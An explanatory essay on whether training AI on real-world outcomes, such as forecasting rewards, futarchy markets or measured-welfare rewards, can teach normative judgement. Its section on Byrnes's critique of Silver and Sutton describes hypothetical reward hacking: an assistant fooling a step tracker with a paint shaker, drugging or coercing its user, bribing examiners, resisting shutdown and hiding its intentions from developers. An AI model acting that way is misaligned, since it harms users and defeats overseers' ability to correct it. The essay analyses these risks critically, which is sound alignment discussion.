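# Can training on real-world outcomes teach an AI to judge what is good?

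## What training on outcomes rewards, and what it leaves out

Outcome-grounded training rewards an AI system based on what later happens in the world, rather than on a rater's opinion of its answer. Forecasting is its simplest use. A developer asks a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) for the probability of some event, finds out whether the event happened, and adjusts the model according to how close the probability came. For most open-ended questions, developers have instead relied on people, or on other models standing in for people, to grade answers. Raters sometimes reward flattery or confident errors, whereas an election result doesn't depend on how persuasive the forecast was.

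By late 2026, AI forecasters roughly matched very good human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. Could the same kind of training teach an AI to make sound normative judgements? These are judgements about what is good or desirable, or what ought to be done, rather than about what is or will be the case. The answer depends largely on what the training rewards.

### From a question to a reward

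*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fixed parts of a training example with a question about a spaceflight. On 12 December 2023, someone asks whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. The model may use only what people knew when the question was asked. The question resolves as yes on 14 March 2024.

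Suppose the model had given the flight a 0.7 probability of success. Its Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The flight succeeded, so the score would have been (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it had failed, the score would have been 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25.

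To train the model on these scores, the developer has it answer the same question several times. Its reasoning and final probability vary between attempts. The training software compares the scores and adjusts the model's weights to make reasoning that ended in better scores more likely and other reasoning less likely. It repeats this for thousands of questions.

The choice of score matters, because a badly chosen one teaches the model to misreport. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. One line of algebra is enough to show this. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q and reports p, its expected score is

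q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in the first term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.25 from reporting 0.9, so exaggeration makes the expected score worse. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and result would encourage exaggeration, though it looks just as reasonable, because someone who believes 0.7 would do best by claiming certainty. The other term, q(1 − q), shrinks as well-founded beliefs move towards 0 or 1, so the rule also rewards knowing more.

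### Two training runs

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model, with 14 billion adjustable weights, on 10,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket, a betting site where people trade on events for real money. The reward was the negative of the Brier score. Each question came with news headlines from before the forecast date. The researchers went through the questions in chronological order and only once, because a second pass would have let the model memorise the answers. A later run added 100,000 questions that another model had written from news articles.

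The best version, which pooled seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190 on 1,265 test questions from a later period. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. Training therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

In this run, a proper scoring rule did not guarantee honest probabilities in practice. A standard training algorithm rescales the rewards within each question, which weakened the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. The resulting model put 39.3% of its forecasts in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the rescaling, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers became gibberish or switched from English to Chinese mid-sentence. Turtel and colleagues therefore deducted reward for nonsense and for missing explanations, so the reward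 now depended partly on the text of the answers and not only on outcomes.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, separated forecasting from determining outcomes more strictly. The model being trained saw only news from before the cutoff, while a second, frozen model read later articles and determined whether the event had happened, without seeing any forecasts. The training set had 5,120 questions. The reward this time was the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it punishes confident mistakes more severely.

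Turtel and colleagues kept the Brier score for evaluation. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's score fell from 0.247, hardly better than answering 50% to every question, to 0.179. A model about seven times the size scored 0.211. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, halved. All the events were over before training began, so the forecasts, unlike a working adviser's, could not have influenced them.

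### How good the forecasters have become

Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. Comparing AI with people therefore requires asking both the same questions, and two organisations have supplied most of the evidence from such comparisons.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round in which the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute concedes that this comparison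 is weakened because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also disputes the claim, arguing that AI forecasters anchored to market prices will move only when the market moves. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its concern is fair.

Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by recruiting professional forecasters afresh and hiding their answers from the bots. It pools the forecasts of ten professionals and those of ten bots, then computes a head-to-head score on which zero means equal performance and a negative number means the humans did better. According to Metaculus, the bots' score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. Neither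 of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time. However, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that the contest's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that its questions run for only four months.

Near-parity is therefore a reasonable reading for systems with search tools and specialised software, but not for models on their own. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models that were given only the text of each question. On recent questions, four Claude models, none of them the newest at the time, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always guessing the overall frequency of yes.

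Policy advice needs conditional forecasts, which are harder because they compare what will happen if we do something with what will happen if we don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post that draws on conversations with the institute's staff, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier. The experts thought the systems had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because the condition may come true for reasons that also affect the result. For example, a town might close a street only after its traffic has thinned, and injuries would then be low with or without the closure.

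### The closed street

Suppose AI forecasters overcome all of these problems. A town deciding whether to close its main street to cars consults two advisers whose forecasts are as good as possible. Both predict that the closure will prevent four injuries a year and reduce shop income by 400,000 euros.

The first adviser values an avoided injury at 150,000 euros. Four avoided injuries are therefore worth 600,000 euros to her, which is 200,000 more than the lost income, so she recommends closing the street. The second adviser recommends keeping it open because he values an avoided injury at 50,000 euros, which puts the total 200,000 below the lost income.

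If the town closes the street and counts injuries for a year, it can score both forecasts. The Brier score as defined above needs yes/no questions, but the town can ask whether injuries will fall by at least three, at least four and so on, a method Lee and colleagues describe. Because the two advisers made the same forecast, their scores are identical, and would be even if the forecast had turned out badly wrong.

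Good forecasts can end a practical dispute like this one without anyone changing their mind about values. The advisers disagree about what to do only while the income lost per avoided injury is between 50,000 and 150,000 euros, and here it is 100,000. If closure prevented ten injuries at the same total cost, the figure would drop to 40,000 and both would close the street, without either changing the price they put on an avoided injury.

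A judgement about means concerns how to achieve an end that somebody has already accepted. "If you want fewer injuries, close the street" is an example, and counting injuries for a year provides direct evidence about it. A judgement about final ends concerns what is worth having for its own sake, and how much of one such thing is worth giving up for another. In practice the two are mixed. The second adviser may have settled on 50,000 euros because he pictures sprained wrists, and hospital records showing many broken hips would give him a reason to reconsider. Shop income matters mostly for what it does for shopkeepers and their families, so the weight he gives it also depends on beliefs that could prove false. Correcting such beliefs might greatly reduce the disagreement between the advisers. Philosophers have long disputed whether facts could ever resolve such a disagreement completely,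 in the debate about the is–ought gap.

### Three things to do with an outcome

People who speak of an AI "learning from outcomes" may have quite different arrangements in mind.

The training runs above used each outcome to score the model's forecast of it. A model gets the same reward for correctly predicting four more injuries on a street as for correctly predicting four fewer, so the reward does not favour the safer street.

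The town can also use the forecast to choose what to do. It might make it a rule to close any street where the predicted savings from fewer injuries, at a set price per injury, exceed the predicted loss. The forecaster's reward still depends only on accuracy, and whoever wrote the rule sets the price. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that the real challenge may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts rather than producing them.

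A developer can instead reward the outcome itself, which trains the AI to bring results about rather than only predict them. For example, an AI in charge of the town's traffic could gain reward for each injury avoided and lose reward for each euro of income lost. But someone has to set the exchange rate between injuries and euros before training starts. Training could succeed by its own measure whether the rate is 150,000 euros per injury, which teaches the AI to close streets like this one, or 50,000, which teaches it to leave them open.

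Decision theory has a standard formula that shows where the missing piece sits. The expected value of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of each outcome if one takes the action, and U(o), its utility, is how good that outcome would be. A proper scoring rule takes in the probabilities and the outcome that occurred. U appears nowhere in it. Replace the utilities with any others, even with their exact opposites, and every forecasting score stays as it was. The score constrains only the probabilities.

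Training a language model on forecasts may well change the values it expresses, because the same weights produce its forecasts and its opinions. Forecasting skill might also carry over to those opinions. But the reward depends only on the forecasts, so it doesn't measure whether any change in the opinions is an improvement.

Similar forecasts can lead to different decisions even when only money is at stake. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four AI agents forecast all 104 matches and bet on them. The agents made the same top pick in 92% of matches, yet their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. This example is weaker than that of the two advisers, because agents can share a favourite and still give it different probabilities, and nothing suggests that the four had different aims. When aims also differ,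 agreement on the facts will do even less to settle what to do.

There are several proposals for supplying U, or for doing without a separate source of it. Futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's scheme, leaves values to voters and their representatives and uses betting markets only to predict which policies would serve those values. Another approach rewards an AI according to measured welfare, so that it learns to favour whatever raises the measure. A third replaces the question of value with a forecast of what people will say about a decision after living with its results. A more demanding version forecasts what they would say if they were fully informed and had reflected well, though nobody may ever give that verdict. Some expect that no separate source is needed, because the habits that make a good forecaster should also improve judgements of value. Others object to all of these proposals,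 arguing that no record of outcomes can settle what is good and that any scheme that seems to do so has brought in a value premise from somewhere else.

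## Futarchy: vote on the measure of welfare, bet on what raises it

Under Robin Hanson's futarchy, elected representatives write their values into a measure of national welfare, and betting markets predict only what would raise it. With this division of labour, training an AI on real-world outcomes would not need to teach it to judge what is good. A well-trained AI forecaster could trade in the markets, or even replace them, while people continued to specify how much they value each outcome, which forecasting scores don't measure.

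The main statement of the idea is Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), which he revised for years before publishing a journal version in 2013. He describes it as engineering rather than science, and wants to raise confidence in the design just enough to justify building a prototype.

### Why Hanson wants markets

Hanson thinks futarchy looks attractive to anyone who accepts three assumptions. The first is that democracies fail largely because they don't combine what their citizens separately know. The second is that speculative markets combine this knowledge better than any other general institution. The third is that people can tell, after the fact, a rich and happy nation from a poor and miserable one.

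To support the claim about democracies, Hanson cites a survey in which only 29% of American adults could name their congressman. Ignorant voters would do little harm if they deferred to people who knew more, but he argues that policy on tariffs and immigration follows public opinion more closely than expert advice. He also blames a good part of the huge differences in growth between nations over two centuries on policies that the relevant experts knew were bad. The claim about democracies is probably the weakest of the three assumptions, because a bad policy can survive even when everyone knows it is bad, as long as it benefits somebody powerful. Hanson replies that if a government has to appease a group that could overthrow it, the legislature can give extra weight in the welfare measure to the outcomes that group likes.

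Hanson's evidence for markets is better. Betting markets came closer than major opinion polls to American presidential results in 451 of 596 comparisons. At Hewlett-Packard, they beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. Markets do well because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it, while people who are often wrong lose money and therefore influence. Hanson concedes that nobody had compared markets directly with academic institutions. The successes also come from questions that resolve fairly soon and without dispute, unlike a nation's welfare over twenty years. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson replies to the critic Sunil Suri that any system for choosing policies by their long-run effects has to estimate those effects somehow. That is fair, but it doesn't show that markets are still more accurate than the alternatives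 on long-run questions.

On measurement, Hanson observes that we can be confident that Ethiopians are, on average, less satisfied with their lives than Swedes, even if we have no idea what a particular Ethiopian should eat for lunch. Economists already recommend policies because statistics suggest that they raise GDP, the total value of what a country produces. Traders can read the same statistics, so he thinks those economists should be just as willing to accept a market's estimate. This argument will not persuade anyone who objects to judging policies by GDP, and Hanson offers them a broader measure.

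### What the legislature would write down

He calls the broader measure GDP+. Its simplest version takes the square root of each year's GDP and averages the results, weighting each year a few per cent less than the one before. A slightly richer version divides the population into groups, such as by region, age or income, and adds up the square roots of each group's GDP. Legislators could later add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality, "cultural prowess" and happiness.

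The square root reflects a value judgement about inequality. If two groups each produce 100 units, their square roots add up to 10 + 10 = 20. If one group then rises to 144 while the other falls to 64, total output grows from 200 to 208, but the square roots still add up to 12 + 8 = 20. A legislature that adopts this formula has decided that eight extra units exactly make up for that much inequality, whereas one that simply added up output would count the change as an improvement. Traders could not establish which formula is right by doing more research.

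Other choices are just as clearly about values. Hanson suggests, as an example, giving anyone in the world 10% of a citizen's weight, and allies, possible children and likely immigrants 50%. The formula could include rights by applying a heavy penalty for each violation. He would use judges to assess things that are hard to count. For example, independent commissions could rank the beauty and comfort of city centres around the world, and the measure would include the median ranking.

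He doesn't expect anyone to write all this at once. Representatives would start with something like GDP and then debate amendments. Supporters of a change would point to real or imaginary choices that the new formula gets right and the old one gets wrong. Opponents would look for the reverse, and the representatives would decide which errors they could accept.

### Two prices for one street

The town that is considering closing its main street shows how the betting works. Its council writes a welfare measure, W, that runs from 0 to 1 and covers the year after the decision. W adds up shop income, 150,000 euros for each injury avoided, and other things that the closure would not affect. The council scales W so that a net benefit of 200,000 euros raises it by 0.04.

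An exchange then offers a contract that pays W euros once the town has measured W. It runs two conditional markets in this contract, one where trades count only if the street closes and one where they count only if it stays open. After some weeks of trading, the contract costs 0.62 euros in the closure market and 0.58 in the other.

A trader expects W to reach 0.65 if the street closes, so she buys at 0.62. If the street closes, she makes three cents if W comes out at 0.65 and loses two if it comes out at 0.60. If the street stays open, the exchange cancels the trade and returns her 62 cents.

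The refund is what makes the price informative. Write c for the chance that the street closes, p for the price, and m for the value of W that she expects if it does close. Her expected profit is

c × (m − p) + (1 − c) × 0 = c(m − p).

This is positive whenever m is greater than p, however likely the closure is. So she buys when the price is below her estimate of W with the street closed, and sells when it is above. As traders with different information do the same, the price should settle near their pooled estimate.

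Hanson's basic rule is that a proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would raise welfare. He suggests counting an estimate as clear if the price difference, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks, is at least twice the usual gap between offers to buy and offers to sell. If 0.62 in the closure market against 0.58 in the other market passes that test, the street closes. Contracts in the closure market pay out a year later. Everyone in the other market gets a refund, so nobody learns whether 0.58 was a good forecast.

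Nobody asked the traders what an injury is worth. If the council had used the second adviser's 50,000 euros per injury instead of the first's 150,000, traders who shared the advisers' forecast would have priced the closure market 0.04 below the other one, and the street would have stayed open. The traders would have bid differently with the same beliefs about traffic and shopping.

The traders also don't need to want what the council wants. Someone who loves driving down the main street can still expect to make money by buying closure contracts if she thinks closure will raise W. Hanson argues that even rich and selfish speculators could approve policies that hurt the rich, because each of them has little influence over policy but a lot over his own winnings. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, he says the system could produce anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on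 what voters want and what speculators think would deliver it.

A shopkeeper who fears the closure might try to sway the decision by selling closure contracts until the price drops. Hanson replies that other traders could then make easy profits by buying the contracts, and he cites laboratory and field studies in which would-be manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. His reply depends on other traders having enough money and interest to buy what the shopkeeper sells, which seems more likely when the decision concerns a national budget than when it concerns one street.

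A more technical difficulty is that conditional prices, like other conditional forecasts, may not show what a decision would cause. In 2025 the blogger Dynomight gave an example that Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads. Traders learn which result it is a day before the markets close. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar for heads, and refunds the other market. Before the result is known, A is the better coin, yet a contract on B is worth more, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses and buyers get their money back. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment with real traders, they did bid B far above A, although the prices were right by the time the markets closed. Hanson accepts the result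 and attributes it to new information arriving after prices form but before somebody decides. He suggests letting the market itself make the decision at a short, announced time, and letting people with inside information trade. In *Decision Selection Bias* he also proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have passed. He expects this to correct the estimates for leaving things as they are, but not necessarily those for adopting a change. These precautions look workable when a market decides on a fixed date whether to close a street. They are harder to arrange when a mayor who knows things the traders don't uses the prices only as advice, which is probably how a cautious town would begin.

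### Can voters choose values without choosing means?

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, generally admires his work but doubts that futarchy could succeed except in a very partial way. Cowen (2007), in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?*, stresses that democracy lets people express themselves and maintains public morale and cohesion, however well or badly it finds good policies. He also writes of the slogan, "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated." He gives no example, but one is easy to find in the town.

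A voter tells the council that she values parking because she thinks most customers at her brother's shop come by car. Her stated value therefore rests partly on a belief about what helps the shop, and that belief may be false. The council adds 4,000 euros to the welfare measure for every parking space. Someone then proposes replacing 40 spaces with a bus stop. Traders expect the bus stop to raise shop income by 100,000 euros and to change nothing else, but the lost spaces take 160,000 euros off the measure. They therefore bet that the measure will fall, and the council rejects the plan. This happens even if every trader knows that the brother's shop would do better with the bus stop, because the measure they are betting on includes the voter's mistake.

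Hanson anticipated a similar problem. Representatives who wanted a particular road could add a term to the definition of welfare that jumps when the road is built, and speculators would then have to agree that the road raises welfare. He would let courts strike down definitions that too directly serve a specific policy "whose rationale is based on other measurable outcomes". Parking seems to fit that description, but a judge would have to find out why voters want it, and different voters may have different reasons.

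Hanson would also add a market that can veto a proposal if traders expect it to lower welfare as the legislature will define it a year later. If a flaw in the formula is about to let a bad policy through, traders can bet that the legislature will notice and fix it. The veto wouldn't save the bus stop, because it can only block policies and the flawed formula has already blocked this one. With the veto, traders still needn't share anyone's values, but they do have to predict how the legislature's values will change.

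One could probably sort out the parking case by asking the voter "why?" until she named something she wanted for its own sake. But Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004) that some words are hard to sort this way. His example is "cruel". A parent who says that her child's teacher is very cruel has criticised him both as a teacher and as a man, and she can't simply add that he is a good man without puzzling her listeners. Yet a historian can use the same word to report that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions, which is a claim about causes. Philosophers call such words thick ethical concepts, because they describe and evaluate at once.

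Defenders of a clean division between fact and value have tried to separate description from evaluation in words like "rude" and "cruel." R. M. Hare held that "rude" is just descriptive. He cited a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting at him and afterwards admitted, with a grin, that the punch had been rude, evidently without thinking any worse of it. Others split "cruel" into a plain description plus an attitude of disapproval. Putnam replied, in a passage quoted in the Mises Review, that nobody can say what the plain description is without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Causes suffering" doesn't work, because dentists cause suffering too. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, agrees that the distinction fails, but he finds it too good to be true that the mere existence of such words is enough to refute it.

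Legislators who want to use futarchy to reduce cruelty in prisons have to decide how to measure it. They could list specific harms, such as hours of solitary confinement and injuries caused by guards. Traders can forecast those numbers, but a warden can be cruel in ways that nobody thought to list. Legislators could instead send a panel into the prisons every year to score them for cruelty. The panel could count any kind of cruelty it found, but traders would then have to forecast a moral judgment.

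Futarchy can still run even if Putnam is entirely right. The markets need a number that arrives later and that traders can't set themselves, but that number can depend on value judgments. Hanson's design already includes commissions on the beauty of city centres, which work like the prison panel. The slogan does become less accurate, because voters no longer settle all the values in advance. The panel settles some of them afterwards, and voters may disagree with it.

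Hanson replied to Cowen that he had never called the separation easy. He goes further in his reply to Suri, arguing from decision theory that we must collapse all our values into a single measure anyway if our actions are to be consistent. He adds that a reform can be worth having even if it doesn't improve how people vote on values, as long as it doesn't make that worse. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he says that he would change how democracy gathers information but "leave the value part alone". In his paper he notes that voters could still express themselves in elections, though now mainly about values. When Cowen told a newspaper that he wouldn't want prediction markets to run an entire government, Hanson replied in *Cowen Disses Futarchy* that one could say the same of elections, judges or a free press, which are all far simpler than the problems they deal with.

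Hanson appeals to decision theory, which shows that a perfectly consistent chooser acts as if she had a single scale of value. But his proposal needs a few hundred legislators to have such a scale as a group, and to be able to write it down before seeing the choices it will govern. Decision theory doesn't establish either.

Futarchy would probably also change the values that legislators act on. Today a councillor can vote for a playground and against a crossing without stating what preventing an injury is worth. Under futarchy she would have to put a number on it, and the number might not match how she would have voted. In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, part of a dispute with the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, Hanson concedes that defining an explicit measure would introduce deviations from the values that legislators would have expressed case by case. He thinks these deviations could do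 good as well as harm, by smoothing out erratic votes. He may be right, but Cowen's worry has most force here, because a legislature that separates its values from its beliefs may well change those values in the process.

### Optimism's grants contest

Hanson recommended trying futarchy first where people already agree on the measure of success. A company could run a market in its own shares where trades count only if the board dismisses the chief executive. A central bank could use markets to set interest rates once the government had written down how it weighs growth against inflation and unemployment. A nation would consider futarchy only after such trials.

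In 2025 Optimism, a collective that supports a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain, ran a test on the scale of the early trials. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a contest between a betting market and the collective's Grants Council. Each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project was to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's own currency. The measure was growth from 20 March to 12 June in "total value locked" (TVL), the dollar value of the funds that users have deposited in a project. Only deposits on the Superchain counted.

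After the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters remained, most of them new to Optimism's affairs. They made 5,898 trades, all with play money.

TVL grew by about 32.5 million dollars more among the market's five picks than among the council's top five. Both chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the difference came from the three picks they didn't share. Most of it came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two best performers, but also the worst performer chosen by either side. Optimism concludes that the market did at least as well as the council. Even that is generous given only three differing picks and one outlier, and a rerun could easily favor the council.

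The prices were poor forecasts. The market predicted that its five picks would gain a total of about $239 million. One commenter put the actual gain at around $31 million, which fits Optimism's statement that the forecasts were about $200 million too high. Optimism suspects that play money partly caused the error, since traders lost no real money by exaggerating. Some traders may also have pushed up prices to win grants for projects they favoured.

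Futarchy can still work with inflated prices if they are all inflated by the same amount, because the rule depends only on which price is higher. But the market ranked Rocket Pool first, with a predicted gain of $59 million, and the project finished with a Superchain TVL of zero. Rocket Pool had been trying to get its token, rETH, used more widely on the Superchain, while the measure counted only deposits in Rocket Pool itself, so the grant could have achieved everything the project hoped for without raising its measured TVL. The council made a similar mistake by ranking the project second. Both the market and the council seem to have judged the project by what they assumed the measure meant rather than by its definition.

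A commenter who was apparently on the Grants Council, though speaking only for themselves, also objected to the comparison. They said the council normally studies detailed plans for how each project would use its grant, but this time received little more than names on a spreadsheet, and some voting slots stayed blank. They thought picking projects at random would have made a better comparison. A reply on Optimism's behalf said the council had been free to run its usual process and was advised to do so. Whoever was at fault, a council choosing with so little information was a weaker benchmark than Optimism intended.

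These results don't show that the grants caused any growth. Optimism left that question to a follow-up impact analysis. It warned that the small sample, spillovers between projects, market swings and outside influences would limit any causal claim. The contest made the problem worse by ranking projects by how much traders expected them to grow, whereas Hanson's rule would compare each project's expected growth with and without a grant. A project that was about to grow quickly anyway could therefore win money it didn't need.

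Before trading began, Optimism chose growth in TVL as its goal for the season, and it judged both the forecasters and the council by that measure. The forecasters had no reason to consider whether more deposits were worth having. A council member who preferred a project for its safety or usefulness would have scored worse.

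## The case for rewarding an AI by measured welfare

A measure of how well people's lives are going would be a better goal than growth in deposits. A developer who had such a measure could reward an AI for raising it, and the AI would learn from real outcomes what makes people better off.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make an influential argument for rewards of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver was a key contributor to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top Go players. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They focus mainly on capability, arguing that a system that learns from human data can't get far beyond what humans already know, so the next generation will have to learn from the consequences of its own actions.

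### Grounded rewards

An expert can grade a cake recipe by reading it and saying whether it looks good, which Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. Or somebody can bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was tasty. They call this report a grounded reward, because it measures an effect of the recipe. Unlike an AI graded by the expert, one graded by eaters can discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises.

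Many grounded rewards involve no one's opinion. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a health assistant based on resting heart rate, sleep and activity; a language tutor based on exam results; and a climate scientist's AI based on carbon dioxide levels. They list more than twenty such signals, including profit, "likes", hunger, pleasure and pain. Some of these have little to do with welfare, so the scheme needs a way to choose among them.

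In their sketch the user does the choosing. She types "improve my fitness", and a neural network converts her request into a formula for the reward. A very simple version might be

R = w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ depend on her goal. The assistant learns to do whatever raises R. Now and then she also reports how satisfied she is, and a separate learning process adjusts the weights to raise her satisfaction. If she says she is exhausted, the weight on steps might fall and the weight on sleep rise. The signals arrive all day, so a few reports from her can steer a great deal of learning.

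In the formula for expected value, R takes the place of U, and her satisfaction reports shape R. The assistant treats a low heart rate as good only because it goes with a satisfied user. Silver and Sutton come close to this in a footnote, where they say that one may view human feedback as the overall objective and the other signals as a way of reaching it. So their scheme can teach an AI what is good only as far as reported satisfaction tracks what is good. The reports also cover only one person's satisfaction. If her treadmill wakes the neighbours at five, the formula doesn't count the harm to them unless it bothers her too.

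The health assistant and the tutor are proposals, and the paper reports no results from either. But the wider programme is well funded. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which will build on his work in reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was worth $5 billion by September 2026.

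### A step counter on a paint shaker

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. He works full time on how to give such AI safe motives, and he thinks their plan for doing so would end in disaster.

If the reward depends on the steps that a wearable tracker registers, the assistant could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. If sleep is rewarded, it could drug her to make her sleep longer, and the language tutor could bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. A sufficiently capable assistant could force her to exercise and stop her from switching the assistant off. Byrnes argues that adding her feedback to the reward doesn't solve this, because the assistant could also coerce her into giving good feedback. Developers now respond to such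 behaviour by switching the system off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to stay profitable, until a system plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide its intentions.

Silver had anticipated some of this on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He imagined a system that makes too many paperclips, notices that it is distressing people, and changes course because its overall goal is human wellbeing. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". The paper makes a similar argument and concedes that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

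Byrnes replies by imagining a reward with a hundred adjustable weights, which the user changes by pressing a "good" or "bad" button. If every setting of the weights rewards something dangerous when a powerful system pursues it hard enough, the user can only choose among dangers. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit", but acknowledges that the paper is vague and he may have misread the design.

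Silver and Sutton are probably right that the user could correct a bad reward in time if the assistant can only send messages. Byrnes is more convincing about systems that act freely in the world, because neither the paper nor the podcast explains why such a system would let anyone correct it. Limiting the reward to the next hour might remove the incentive to plan against the user. It would also give up the long-term planning that made the idea attractive, and most of what makes a life go well takes longer than an hour to show.

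Sutton answered Byrnes on X. He has said publicly that the danger is overstated. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he said that certain people and organisations stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. That is a claim about their motives, and the paint shaker would still work if it were true.

A commenter under Byrnes's post gave a more substantial reply: gaming the reward also makes an AI less useful, for instance when it writes papers that look good but are wrong, so developers may have to solve the problem before they can build very capable systems. Byrnes answered that developers could work around the problem with a reward button that people press only when they are sure the job is done. If the job is to make money, they can wait until the money is in the bank. This would produce a profitable AI that cares about nobody. The button would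 also work much less well for welfare than for money, because people can check a bank balance far more easily than whether an assistant has improved their lives.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes has since called for sustained research on the problem. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, suggests studying human social instincts, which seem to show that some reward functions produce agents who aren't ruthless.

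Much of his critique concerns what an AI would want, not what it could judge correctly. In his example, an observer sees Ahmed queue for ice cream. She learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but she won't want to join the queue unless she already likes ice cream. An AI could likewise learn exactly what makes people's lives go well and be indifferent to it. It might still make an excellent adviser if its only job were to forecast, because it would then have no reason to use a paint shaker unless shaking made the step count easier to predict.

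### From a forecast to a recommendation

The philosophical case for measured welfare is therefore strongest when the AI forecasts the measure and people act on the forecast. For the town with the busy main street, the argument would run:

- Closing the street would raise total life satisfaction more than leaving it open.
- The town ought to do whatever would raise total life satisfaction most.
- Therefore the town ought to close the street.

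The claim about what closure would do is a conditional forecast, and training on outcomes could plausibly make an AI good at those. But the conclusion also requires a bridge premise about what the town ought to do, which no forecast supplies.

This approach is attractive because a single bridge premise can replace many separate judgments about value. The two advisers needed a price for an avoided injury, and a council writing a formula for futarchy would need prices for noise, parking and much else. If life satisfaction is the standard, researchers can derive these prices from surveys. They estimate how far a typical injury lowers the victim's satisfaction and how far losing 10,000 euros lowers a shopkeeper's, then compare the two to value the injury in euros. If both advisers accepted this standard, their disagreement about values would become a disagreement about facts, and both could discover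 that their own prices were wrong.

People might reject either of the two views that the bridge premise combines. The first is that only welfare matters to the decision, and the second is that life satisfaction tracks welfare. Someone who thinks welfare consists in feeling good from day to day could accept the first view and reject the second. Someone who thinks residents have a right to a safe street, regardless of how it affects their satisfaction, rejects the first. Using total satisfaction is a further choice, because it treats a one-point gain as equally good whether the person is miserable or contented.

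A defender could instead claim only that raising welfare is one good reason for doing something, which hardly anyone disputes. But then the AI's forecast shows only that there is a good reason to close the street. Somebody else has to decide whether the reasons against closing it are stronger.

### Four measures, one street

Governments already use several measures of welfare that an AI could forecast or a developer could use as a reward. Hanson's proposed GDP+ would have combined some of them by vote.

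| Measure | How it is computed | What it leaves out | Whose welfare it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | The market value of everything a country produces in a year, minus what producers use up along the way | Unpaid care, leisure, health, how income is shared | People in proportion to the money they earn and spend |
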